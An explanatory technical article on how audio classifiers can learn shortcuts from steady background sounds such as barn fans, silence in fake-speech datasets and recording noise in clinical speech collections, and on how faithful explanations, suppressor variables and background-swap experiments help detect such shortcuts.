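# Steady background noise as a shortcut in audio classifiers, and what faithful explanations reveal about it

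## Sound classifiers, steady background noise and explanation masks

An audio classifier is a program that assigns a label to a sound recording, such as the species of a calling bird or the health of a flock of chickens. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on recordings that people have labelled. Training adjusts the network until its labels match the human ones. It does not restrict which sounds the network uses to do so, and recordings made outside a studio contain many sounds besides the one of interest.

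In a poultry barn where some birds have a respiratory infection, a microphone picks up both their coughs and the noise of a ventilation fan. A classifier correctly labels a five-second clip "unhealthy". The cough may have produced that output, but the fan may have too, if fans happened to run more often in the training recordings of sick birds. *AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on poultry recordings with the labels "healthy" and "unhealthy". It classes ventilation noise as a stationary artifact, which is a sound from the recording conditions whose statistical properties stay the same throughout a clip. The cough is the target sound, which the classifier should judge.

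### From a clip to a probability

A microphone delivers a waveform, which is a long list of air-pressure readings. *Automatic chick cough detection system based on improved audio spectrogram convolutional transformer* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built for farms. It uses 16,000 readings per second, so a five-second clip holds 80,000 numbers. Like most audio classifiers, the detector first converts these numbers into a spectrogram, a grid of sound energy by time frame and frequency bin.

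To make the grid, a program slides a short window along the waveform. At each position it applies a Fourier transform, which splits the readings inside the window into their component frequencies, and stores the strength of each frequency, usually as a logarithm. Each position gives one column of the grid. With T time frames and F frequency bins, the spectrogram is a T × F table X, where X(t, f) is the energy in frame t at frequency f. Cai and colleagues use a window of 2,048 readings, move it 512 readings at a time, and group the frequencies into 128 bands on the mel scale, which, roughly like human hearing, separates low pitches more finely than high ones. If the barn clip has 500 frames of a hundredth of a second each and 128 bands, its grid has 64,000 cells.

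The network passes this grid through layers of learned filters to produce a list of numbers h(t) for each frame, describing the sound at that moment. A clip needs one label, so the network has to merge the frames, commonly by average pooling over time: z = (h(1) + … + h(T)) / T. In the cough-detection branch of Cai and colleagues' system, z has 256 entries. Two more layers reduce them to a single number, which a squashing function maps to a probability between 0 and 1. If the probability is above 0.5, the system labels the clip as containing a cough.

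Because z is an average over frames, a feature that is active in a fraction ρ of them adds ρ times its strength to z. A 0.2-second cough, the brief event a veterinarian would listen for, covers 20 of the 500 frames, so ρ = 0.04, while a fan that runs throughout has ρ = 1. A fan feature therefore adds as much to z as a cough feature that is 25 times stronger per frame. Taking the maximum over time instead of the average would remove this advantage for longer sounds. Even with averaging, the network need not rely on the fan, because training sets the weight of each feature.

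### What a fan and a cough look like

On the spectrogram, the fan appears as a horizontal band across the full width, and the cough is a short patch a few columns wide. Cai and colleagues report that chick coughs last 0.15 to 0.25 seconds. Their annotators scanned the spectrogram for short spikes of high energy, then listened to each candidate.

Bird calls and fan noise also differ in pitch, but their ranges overlap once the birds are grown. For *Characterizing Sounds of Different Sources in a Commercial Broiler House*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) recorded one flock for eight weeks from the middle of a barn in Mississippi. The calls lay between about 2,500 and 4,400 hertz in the first week and between 1,060 and 2,500 hertz by the eighth, because larger animals make lower sounds. The fans stayed below about 1,450 hertz. A filter that cuts low frequencies would remove most of the fan noise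 early in the flock's life, but later it would also remove some of the bird calls. It would not work for feeders and heaters, whose noise spread from 0 to about 19,000 hertz.

### What "stationary" means

A random signal is stationary when its statistics do not change over time. Strictly, this means that the joint probability distribution of its values at any set of times stays the same when all those times are shifted equally, by any amount.

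Fan noise is steady in the sense that its average loudness, the spread around that average and the share of energy at each frequency stay fixed. The waveform itself still varies, since a constant waveform would be silent. The pressure at the microphone swings up and down many times a second, and no second of fan noise repeats the one before it. On the spectrogram, the cells along one row of the fan's band flicker around a level that stays the same throughout the clip.

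Real fans meet the definition of steady noise only for a limited time. The University of Tennessee's *Time to Prepare Poultry Houses for Winter* (2025) describes a typical timer setting for day-old chicks of 30 seconds on and 270 seconds off. A five-second clip cut at random from that schedule has an 88% chance of containing no fan noise, an 8% chance of containing it throughout and a 3% chance of catching a switch. The fan is therefore almost always steady within a clip, but it starts and stops twelve times in an hour. Its sound can also drift. Yang and colleagues found that the fan's frequencies rose as the flock aged, probably because the controller ran more fans and moved more air. Blades can also make the sound pulse, so that its statistics repeat in a cycle. In a spectrogram, pulses shorter than a time frame average out to an even band, while slower ones appear as a row of separate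 spots.

These slow changes can link the fan to the label. On the Tennessee schedule, the controller keeps the fan on longer as the birds grow, so a clip from an older flock is more likely to contain fan noise. Sickness can also depend on age. In *Enhancing poultry health management through machine learning-based analysis of vocalization signals dataset*, Adebayo, Aworinde and colleagues (2023) raised 100 chicks in Nigeria, treated half of them against respiratory illness, kept the two groups in separate cages and recorded them for 65 days. The untreated birds began to sound sick after day 30. The sick sounds come from one group and from the later weeks, so any background noise peculiar to that cage or those weeks would accompany the label "unhealthy". Adebayo and colleagues placed the microphones to keep background noise out, so such a link could exist but has not been shown. Madabushi and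 colleagues used these recordings, among others, in their experiments.

### Shortcut learning and the limits of a test set

A network that outputs "unhealthy" whenever the fan runs has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. In their best-known example, a network recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow stands on a beach.

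The Clever Hans effect is an older name for the same thing. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was actually reading small changes in the questioner's face and could not answer when the face was out of sight. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to machine learning in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. One case from their work is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

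Networks often learn the shortcut even when they could learn the proper cue. One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the cue that is easiest to fit when several predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that a network tends to rely on a shortcut when the relevant feature is noisier than the irrelevant one. Both conditions could easily hold in a barn, where coughs are brief, vary from bird to bird and are sometimes drowned out by other sounds, while the fan sounds much the same in every clip.

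The usual safeguard in machine learning is a test set, a share of the data held out from training. It exposes a network that has only memorised its examples, but it does not expose a shortcut if the test clips come from the same recordings, because the fan accompanies the label there too. Suppose the fan runs in 95 of every 100 unhealthy clips and in 5 of every 100 healthy ones. A network that detects only the fan is then right 95% of the time on both the training and test sets. In a barn where the fan runs half the time regardless of health, it is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. A network that detects coughs but misses some faint ones might score 93% on the original test set, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score would pick the fan detector.

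Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the point with a toy task. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its performance fell to random guessing when they varied the positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, location and the number of white pixels), and no test on pictures arranged that way can distinguish them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, likewise observe that in model development generally, the validation data engineers use to choose between models often contain the same misleading correlation as the training data.

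Cai and colleagues tested their chick-cough detector in both ways. They first cut 4,000 clips from recordings of a single barn and split them at random. Accuracy averaged 92.3% over five such splits and varied little, but every split used the same barn with the same fans, so this stability doesn't show whether the network relies on fan noise. On 500 clips from another farm with a different ventilation system, accuracy was 89.6%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the different sound of the new fans may explain the loss. The small drop, under three points, is evidence against heavy reliance on the first barn's noise. Such reliance would have helped little anyway, because the clips with and without coughs came from the same barn. Recordings from a second farm are also hard to get. Huang (2025), in *SmartEars*, released 6,000 labelled five-second clips, citing the scarcity of sound data from real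 farms.

### Explanation masks that one can hear

Another way to look for a shortcut is to find which part of the clip drove the prediction. Explanation methods are meant to identify this for a single prediction, typically by scoring the importance of every cell in the spectrogram. Madabushi and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring cells. This gives an explanation mask, a grid E of the same size as the spectrogram, with E(t, f) = 1 where the method marks a cell as important and 0 elsewhere. In the barn clip, a mask of the cough is a small patch about 20 columns wide, and a full mask of the fan is a stripe across all 500 columns.

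Few people can read a mask on a spectrogram as easily as one on a photograph, and a farmer or veterinarian would rather listen. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, therefore turn the marked part back into sound. They multiply the spectrogram by the mask, which sets unmarked cells to zero, and then apply the inverse Fourier transform. This step needs the phase of each frequency, meaning where the wave is in its cycle at each moment. A spectrogram does not store phase, so they take it from the original recording. They also apply the mask to a spectrogram with the full set of frequencies, because the mel scale merges neighbouring frequencies and no calculation can exactly undo the merging. The result is a listenable explanation, in which the listener can hear whether the mask marks the cough or the hum of the fan.

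### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the listener hears the hum. Either the classifier really used the fan, or the explanation method made a mistake. To keep such cases apart, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that an explanation can have. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. For the barn, a plausible mask is one that matches what a poultry veterinarian would point to, namely the cough. An explanation can have either property without the other:

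| The classifier used | The mask marks | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cough | the cough | yes | yes |
| the fan | the fan | yes | no |
| the fan | the cough | no | yes |
| the cough | the fan | no | no |

A mask does the most harm when it marks the cough but the classifier relies on the fan noise, because it gives the veterinarian a reason to trust a classifier that is detecting the fan. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect the same of a court case where a judge sees a model's forecast of reoffending together with a convincing but false account of its reasons. If the mask faithfully marks the fan, a person who listens to it can recognise the hum and distrust the model. Someone has to listen, because an automatic faithfulness score would rate that mask as good.

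Listening cannot settle which line of the table applies, because a mask of the cough sounds the same whether the classifier used the cough or the fan. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement measures only plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness. The listening study by Paissan and colleagues illustrates how the two can differ. Fifteen people rated plausibility by scoring, from 0 to 100, how well each explanation matched the part of the audio that belonged to the predicted class. Extra training that pulled the masks towards the original sound raised the average rating on mixed recordings from 64.0 to 66.7, a small gain for so few listeners. On mixtures of the same kind, a common measure of faithfulness, the share of clips in which the marked part alone made the classifier more confident, fell from 61% to 38%.

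Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, because they cannot observe a network's reasoning and compare it with the mask. They use proxies instead, most often deleting the marked part and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree: if a classifier uses both the cough and the fan, a mask that marks only one of them is partly faithful.

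Even a fully faithful mask may not show which sound caused the classifier's output. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, points out that importance maps for images show which regions a model relies on, but not which features it uses there. The problem is harder with audio because sounds overlap in a way that solid objects in a photograph do not. The fan keeps running while the bird coughs, so a marked cell at a frequency they share contains energy from both.

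## When a steady background sound counts as a shortcut

Almost every farm recording contains some fan, heater or microphone noise, and most of it does no harm. A steady background sound is a shortcut only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The sound correlates with the label in the collected data.
2. The correlation comes from how people collected the data, so it may not hold where they use the classifier.
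3. The classifier can pick up the sound from its input.
4. The classifier's decisions depend on the sound.

### Testing each condition

A developer can check whether the background is correlated with the label by training a simple classifier on only the parts of each clip without bird sounds. If it predicts the labels of held-out clips better than chance, the two are correlated. Such a correlation can arise by luck when there are few recording sessions. Suppose a team records three sessions of sick birds and three of healthy ones, and a fan happens to run in three of the six. There are 20 possible sets of three sessions, all equally likely, and two of them match the labels perfectly, so the fan has a one in ten chance of separating sick from healthy. That chance stays the same even if the team cuts the sessions into thousands of clips.

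The origin of a correlation is harder to establish, because a network can exploit it equally well whatever caused it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) says that shortcuts usually come from confounding, in which an unobserved common cause influences both the label and some feature of the input. In a barn, the common cause could be the cage, if the untreated birds live in a cage next to a fan. The fan would then stop predicting sickness if a farmer moved the sick birds to another cage or replaced the fan with one that sounds different. No statistic computed on the original clips reveals this, so the developer has to know how the recordings were made or get some from elsewhere.

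Recording and preprocessing can remove some or all of a steady sound before the clip reaches the network. A recording with 16,000 readings per second contains nothing above 8,000 hertz, and subtracting each frequency row's average over the clip removes most of a fan's steady level. To test whether the network still picks up the fan, a developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

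We can test whether a classifier depends on the background by changing only the background and checking whether the output changes. Clark and colleagues did the equivalent with pictures. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of their dog pictures and 20% of their cat pictures, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. On new pictures with the same mix, the networks ranked a random dog and a random cat in the right order 92% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, the score fell to 79%. In a second experiment, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The score fell from 97% to 64% when brightness no longer went with the class. Brightness is more like steady fan noise than a watermark is, because it affects the whole picture. Networks trained with the watermark or brightness changes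 spread evenly across the classes scored about 89%, whether or not those changes went with the class in the test pictures.

A classifier's decisions can depend on a sound only if it can detect that sound, so testing for dependence covers both conditions. Checking detectability separately is still useful because it sometimes lets a developer rule out a shortcut before training the classifier.

### Why averaging over time favours a constant sound

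A network that averages its frames can probably learn a steady sound easily. The argument below is derived from a simplified network, not from experiments.

Take a feature that responds to the fan with strength a in every one of T frames, and another that responds to a cough with strength b in τ frames and is zero otherwise. Both also fluctuate at random from frame to frame, with standard deviation σ. Averaging leaves the fan's strength at a and, as before, scales the cough's down to its share of the frames, b × τ/T. It also shrinks T independent fluctuations to σ/√T. For a cough of 25 frames in a clip of 500, or 5% of the frames, the results are:

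| | Fan, in all 500 frames | Cough, in 25 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Strength in an active frame | a | b |
| Strength after averaging | a | 0.05b |
| Fluctuation after averaging | 0.045σ | 0.045σ |
| Signal-to-noise ratio in an active frame | a/σ | b/σ |
| Signal-to-noise ratio after averaging | 22.4a/σ | 1.1b/σ |

Averaging therefore makes the fan feature 22 times as reliable as it was in a single frame, but the cough feature only slightly more reliable. If the network could average only the 25 frames that contain the cough, the cough feature would become five times as reliable. When a cough lasts fewer than √T frames (about 22 here), averaging over all T frames makes its feature less reliable than it was in a single frame.

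The dilution also affects how fast the classifier learns each cue. If the weights on the two averaged features start at zero, the first step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the difference between that feature's mean in unhealthy clips and its mean in healthy ones. With the fan running in 95% of unhealthy clips and 5% of healthy ones, the difference is 0.9a. If every unhealthy clip contains one cough and no healthy clip does, the difference for the cough is 0.05b. When a and b are equal, the weight on the fan initially grows 18 times as fast, even though the cough is the better predictor. Once the classifier can predict most of the labels from the fan, less error remains, so the weight on the cough grows more slowly.

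Several things weaken this result in practice. Neighbouring frames overlap and fluctuate together, so 500 frames contain fewer than 500 independent samples. Differences in fan loudness between clips do not shrink as the clips get longer. Most importantly, b need not equal a, because coughs can be loud and the layers before the averaging step can learn to amplify them, which would offset the dilution.

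Research on pooling, the step that merges the frames, supports parts of the derivation. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (McFee, Salamon and Bello, 2018) points out that averaging suits sounds that fill most of the clip. Taking the maximum instead makes training unstable, because each early update depends on a single frame picked almost at random. In *Joint Analysis of Acoustic Scenes and Sound Events with Weakly labeled Data* (2022), maximum pooling worked well for brief sounds such as cutlery, and averaging worked well for long ones such as a large vehicle. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025) reports that compressing a clip into one summary loses information about brief, scattered sounds.

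Taking the maximum over frames does not always beat averaging them. Wilkinghoff, Yadav and Tan (2026), in *Temporal Pooling Strategies for Training-Free Anomalous Sound Detection with Self-Supervised Audio Embeddings*, compared ways of pooling on five collections of machine sounds. Giving more weight to frames that differ from the clip's average beat plain averaging. With one of their networks, however, plain averaging scored 65.6% and the maximum 64.3%, after they clipped extreme values. These comparisons measure how well detectors find a sound, so they support the claim that averaging dilutes brief events, but they do not show that averaging makes a network rely on a fan rather than a cough.

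### Background that really does predict the class

Some background sounds can be useful evidence. The hum of an office is evidence of keyboard typing, for example, because people type in offices more often than on beaches. *Joint Analysis of Acoustic Scenes and Sound Events with Weakly labeled Data* describes a network trained to identify both the place and the sounds in it. The network's F-score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 32.4% for sounds and 90.7% for places, compared with 30.7% and 85.0% for two separate networks. This suggests that knowing the place helps identify the sounds and vice versa, although the experiment did not isolate steady background noise.

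Whether a classifier's reliance on background sound is a shortcut depends on its intended use. In an app that tags everyday recordings, office hum is legitimate evidence of typing because the two occur together in use as well as in training. If the same network were used in a device meant to detect typing anywhere, its reliance on the hum would be a shortcut.

The problem is harder for a barn classifier if the label is "overheated" instead of "unhealthy". Fans come on when a barn warms up, so fan noise predicts overheating in any barn with a similar controller. A classifier could rely on that noise and be right on most days. But if the fans broke down in hot weather, the birds would overheat in a quiet barn and the classifier would report that they were fine. Because a correlation that holds on average can fail in the case that matters most, a developer has to ask which situations the classifier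 must handle, including rare ones.

Clark and colleagues call any learning from a confounded correlation shortcut learning, and consider it harmless if the correlation is stable. In their example, a genetic disposition causes both the symptoms behind a diagnosis and visible changes in a medical scan. A network that predicts the diagnosis from the scan relies on a confounded correlation, but one that is stable because it has a biological cause. This is shortcut learning by their definition, but not under the four conditions above.

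### Targets that are themselves steady

Machine fault detectors look for changes in the sound of a motor or pump, and these changes may last for the whole recording. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) tests which frequency bands such a detector relies on, using 6- to 18-second recordings of 14 types of machine. A worn bearing may whine throughout such a recording. The whine correlates with the label "faulty" and the detector can pick it up, but it isn't a shortcut. The fault itself causes the sound, so the detector's decisions should depend on it.

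The same fan can therefore be the target sound for a maintenance engineer and an artifact for a veterinarian. Whether a steady sound is a shortcut depends on how it relates to the label and the intended use. A method that rejects every constant sound would also reject the whine. A detector can still learn a shortcut when its target is steady. If engineers recorded all the faulty pumps on a day when a compressor was running nearby, the pump and the compressor would both be steady, and averaging over time would favour neither.

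### Noise used as a reference

A classifier can also use the fan to hear the birds better. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the principle with two measurements of brain activity, which carry over directly to the barn. Let x1 be the energy in a frequency band that contains both bird calls and fan noise, and x2 the energy in a lower band that contains only fan noise. Write s for the call and n for the noise:

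x1 = s + n, x2 = n

The best detector of s computes x1 − x2, which equals s exactly. It gives both bands weights of equal size, although x2 alone contains no information about whether a bird called. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable. It has no association with the label but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

Real frequency bands do not share exactly the same noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse the more general case, in which the noise in the two bands has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best linear detector then computes x1 − (c × s1/s2) × x2, where x1 is the call band and x2 is the fan band. Suppose both standard deviations are 1, c is 0.8, and the call is present half the time, with x1 shifted by +1 when it is present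 and by −1 when it is absent. The call band alone gives the right answer 84% of the time. The fan band alone gives 50%, the same as guessing. Subtracting 0.8 times the fan band from the call band reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6 and raises accuracy to 95%.

In another example from the 2013 study, the best classifier gives the uninformative suppressor twice the weight of the informative measurement. The reference can also come from another moment instead of another frequency. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that compares brain activity before and after a stimulus, and an audio network could similarly compare a cough with the fan noise just before it. An explanation might then mark frames that contain no cough.

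An explanation that marks the fan therefore does not prove that the classifier has learned a shortcut. Wilming and colleagues proved that most of the popular explanation methods they studied give some importance to the suppressor in their example. The common check of deleting a feature and measuring how much the error grows does the same, because deleting x2 puts the noise back. The activation pattern, which scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, gives the suppressor no importance, but its original form applies only to linear models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) traces the confusion to two meanings of "important". A feature can influence the model's decision, or it can have a statistical relation to the label, and a suppressor is important only in the first sense.

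Explanation methods may also mark a feature just because it stands out. Clark and colleagues trained some networks on pictures where a watermark predicted the class, some where it appeared equally often in both classes, and some with no watermark. In all three cases, all five explanation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance. The difference between training with a predictive watermark and training with an evenly spread one explained at most 3% of the variation in the watermark's importance. They tested only one type of network, on pictures, so the figures may differ for spectrograms. Still, the result is a reason to look for other evidence before calling a fan noise a shortcut because an explanation method marked it.

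Changing the sound itself can provide that evidence. Switching the fan off removes n from both bands, so x1 − x2 still equals s. A classifier that uses the fan only as a reference will therefore give the same output, while one that treats fan noise as a sign of sickness will give a different one. Blanking the fan's band on the spectrogram can't distinguish these classifiers, because it removes n from x2 but leaves it in x1, which changes both outputs. A test for dependence should therefore add or remove the fan noise in the whole recording. If the noise in the two bands is imperfectly correlated, the harmless classifier's output will also change a little, but not systematically towards one label.

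Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use such examples to question the idea of a model "using" a feature, since a model can include x2 in its calculation and still produce an output that is statistically independent of it. Clark and colleagues argue that "correcting" a network that only cancels out a watermark would be unnecessary and could reduce its accuracy.

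A fan can be both a reference and a shortcut if it also correlates with the label. Definitions of a suppressor differ on such cases. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that older definitions partly contradict each other, and its own definition allows a suppressor to carry some information about the label. It also notes that features can be informative together when each one alone is not. Suppose a barn has two fans, each running half the time, and every unhealthy clip contains exactly one of them while every healthy clip contains both or neither. Neither fan correlates with the label, but together they determine it completely. The test for correlation should therefore cover the background as a whole as well as each sound separately.

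### Silence in fake-speech detection

The best-measured background cue comes from research on detecting synthetic speech. Most of this research uses the ASVspoof 2019 collection, which contains recordings of people and fakes made by text-to-speech programs (which generate speech from writing) and voice conversion programs (which make one person's recording sound like another person). In this field, "silence" covers two cues. The first is its duration, meaning how long a file runs before and after the speech. This depends on when the speech starts and stops, so it is not a stationary artifact. The second is what the silence contains, such as breaths and the faint hiss of the microphone and room. The hiss is a stationary artifact, and it continues underneath the speech.

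Researchers in this field report the equal error rate. A detector gives each file a score, and a threshold decides whether the file is labeled genuine or fake. Moving the threshold to flag fewer genuine files makes the detector miss more fakes, and vice versa. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of genuine files flagged equals the percentage of fakes missed. A perfect detector has a rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%. Accuracy would be misleading because about 90% of the test files in ASVspoof 2019 are fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would be right about 90% of the time.

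In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only the duration of the silence at the start of each file, and it reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. They also trained a full detector on unedited files. Its error rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when they trimmed the silence at both ends of the test files.

Elabid and Arar (2026) later measured the cue again in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*. The median silence at the start of a test file was 0.77 seconds for genuine speech and 0.05 seconds for fakes, counting as silence anything at least 40 decibels below the loudest moment. A simple classifier given only the lengths of the silences at the start and end had an equal error rate of 18.82% with a 30-decibel cut-off and 23.40% with a 40-decibel cut-off. On a collection of recordings of public figures, the same classifiers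 did no better than chance, with error rates between 49% and 58%. In that collection, the fakes had the longer opening silence, with a median of 0.24 seconds compared with 0.00 for genuine files.

Duration meets all four conditions. It correlates with the label, and the reversal in the second collection shows that the correlation is not a general property of fake speech. Müller and colleagues trace the correlation to the way developers build text-to-speech programs, usually by training them on speech with the silence already trimmed. An attacker could defeat the cue by pasting silence onto a fake. The evidence for dependence comes from Elabid and Arar, who trained small classifiers on the internal numbers of WavLM, a large speech network that they left unchanged. Trimming only the test files raised the error by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the WavLM layer used. For classifiers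 trained on trimmed files, the error rose by at most about 4 points.

Trimming silence removes both its hiss and its duration, so it can't show which of them a detector uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*. Using only the proportion of silence in each file, they distinguished text-to-speech fakes from genuine speech with error rates between 0.2% and 7.9% on the test set. For voice conversion the error was 46% to 47%, close to guessing, because these programs start from a real recording and keep its pauses. They then blanked out the speech and gave a detector only the silent stretches. Its error on the voice-conversion fakes was between 6% and 20%, so the silence in these fakes must differ from silence in genuine speech in what it contains or where it falls.

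The hiss is harder to judge than the duration. Müller and colleagues consider the contents of silence a legitimate cue, since a speech program probably cannot imitate them perfectly. On that view, the forgery itself causes the difference, as a worn bearing causes a whine. But a detector could also learn the hiss of the particular microphones and programs behind one collection. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they replaced the silent stretches with zeros, which keeps their duration but removes their contents. On the 2019 test set, this raised one detector's error from 1.1% to 3.4%. On a later, more varied collection of fakes, it lowered the error of all three detectors they tried, by 3.5% to 9.1% in relative terms. The contents of silence helped that detector on files similar to its training data and slightly hurt it on others, as one would expect if they were partly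 a shortcut. The zeros replaced breaths as well as hiss, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from the steady noise.

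## Experiments that isolate, swap or remove the background

Researchers use three kinds of experiment to find out whether a classifier relies on background sound, and each supports a different conclusion:

| Experiment | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|
| Train a new classifier on background alone | The recordings contain a background cue that predicts the label |
| Run the existing classifier on background alone | This classifier responds to the cue when the target sound is absent |
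| Change the background of ordinary clips | This classifier's decisions depend on the background |

None of them reveals why the background correlates with the label.

### Training a new classifier on the background alone

Researchers have tried this most often on medical speech, where patients and healthy volunteers may have sat in different rooms or used different equipment.

Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, studied two collections of recordings from speakers with and without dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by brain or nerve damage. They separated the speech from the non-speech, trained seven kinds of classifier on each, and tested them on speakers left out of training. On the UA-Speech collection, which has 15 patients and 13 healthy speakers, all seven did better with non-speech than with speech. Six of them correctly classified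 84.5% to 100% of speakers from non-speech alone. The patients' recordings were also noisier, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of −7.6 decibels compared with 3.7 for the healthy speakers. Weak voices would also lower that ratio, but they would not explain the non-speech results, because those classifiers received no speech.

Schu and colleagues' results on the smaller TORGO collection show why this experiment cannot prove that a classifier trained in the usual way relies on the background. A standard classifier given summary statistics of the spectrum identified 88.9% of speakers from non-speech. The same kind of classifier trained on complete recordings identified only 57.8%, where guessing gives about 50%. The classifier trained on complete recordings therefore made little use of the background cue, even though it was present in the data.

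*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reported a more extreme case. The Pitt corpus is a widely used collection in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. Liu and colleagues adapted wav2vec 2.0, a large speech network, to predict the diagnosis from these recordings. Its accuracy was 97.2% on complete recordings and 98.9% when they trained and tested it on the silent stretches alone. They joined the silent stretches of each recording end to end, so the length of individual pauses is unlikely to explain the result. On a Mandarin collection with the same picture task, accuracy was 81.0% for complete recordings and 57.3% for silence, which they consider close to guessing. The Pitt silence therefore contains something that the Mandarin silence does not, which they attribute to background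 noise and other recording conditions.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, asked whether the problem extends to other clinical collections. They computed wav2vec features for complete recordings and for the non-speech stretches alone, then trained the same simple classifier on each. They also repeated everything after running the recordings through noise-removal software. Four of their collections concern a diagnosis. The fifth, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so they predicted whether each recording came from a clinic or a university. The table gives F-scores, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size:

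| Collection | Predicted label | Complete | Non-speech | Complete, denoised | Non-speech, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WoZ | depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

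Classifiers using only the non-speech parts of recordings matched or beat those using complete recordings on three of the five collections. They did worse on the two Parkinson's collections, NeuroVoz and MDVR-KCL, and were no better than guessing on MDVR-KCL. The NeuroVoz team reports recording everyone in the same conditions with the same equipment, which may explain why non-speech was less useful there. However, with two sets of hand-designed acoustic features, classifiers using non-speech did almost as well on NeuroVoz as those using complete recordings (0.71 versus 0.72, and 0.68 versus 0.69).

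Several of these figures are weak evidence. Jouaiti and Ma tested on about a fifth of the speakers, only three people for TORGO, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 is meaningless. Schu and colleagues tested every TORGO speaker in turn and found that an unmodified wav2vec network identified only 57.8% of them from non-speech. The two studies used different classifiers and scores, but the small test set could easily account for much of the disagreement. The depression result is also less impressive than it looks, because about three quarters of the DAIC-WoZ speakers are not depressed and always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66.

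Jouaiti and Ma also trained classifiers on the first second of each recording and tested them on complete recordings. The scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, which Jouaiti and Ma take as a sign that the classifiers learned something other than the disorder. This argument is reasonable for TORGO, where 85% of the opening seconds contain no speech. It is much weaker for NeuroVoz, where only 10% of them lack speech, and the score was higher for NeuroVoz (0.78) than for TORGO (0.73). Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that their experiments neither identify what else the classifiers learned nor show that it accounts for all of their performance.

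The UCLASS result shows that a recording can reveal where it was made, even without speech. *When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (2026) reports a similar effect in underwater recordings. Acoustic features correctly identified which of two microphone models was used for 74% to 86% of the recordings, compared with 50% by guessing.

When recording conditions correlate with the diagnosis, researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing which groups to compare. *Comparator Loss* (2025) describes a collection in which the healthy speakers and the patients came from different sources, so a model that separates these groups may partly be detecting recording conditions. Patients whose speech was already affected and patients whose speech was not used the same recording service, so comparing those two groups is less likely to be confounded in this way.

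### A control that came out clean

Training on background can also help rule out a shortcut. In *Unheard but Recognizable*, Kapash, Rom and Zamir (2026) tested whether musical instruments can be recognised from sound above 20,000 hertz, which people cannot hear. A network given only those frequencies identified the right source among 11 instruments and the human voice about 82% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The network might have learned the electronic noise of the recording equipment, since studios and microphones varied between sessions.

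Kapash and colleagues therefore trained and tested the same kind of network on quiet moments from the unedited recordings. Accuracy was about chance, so constant equipment noise is unlikely to explain the 82%.

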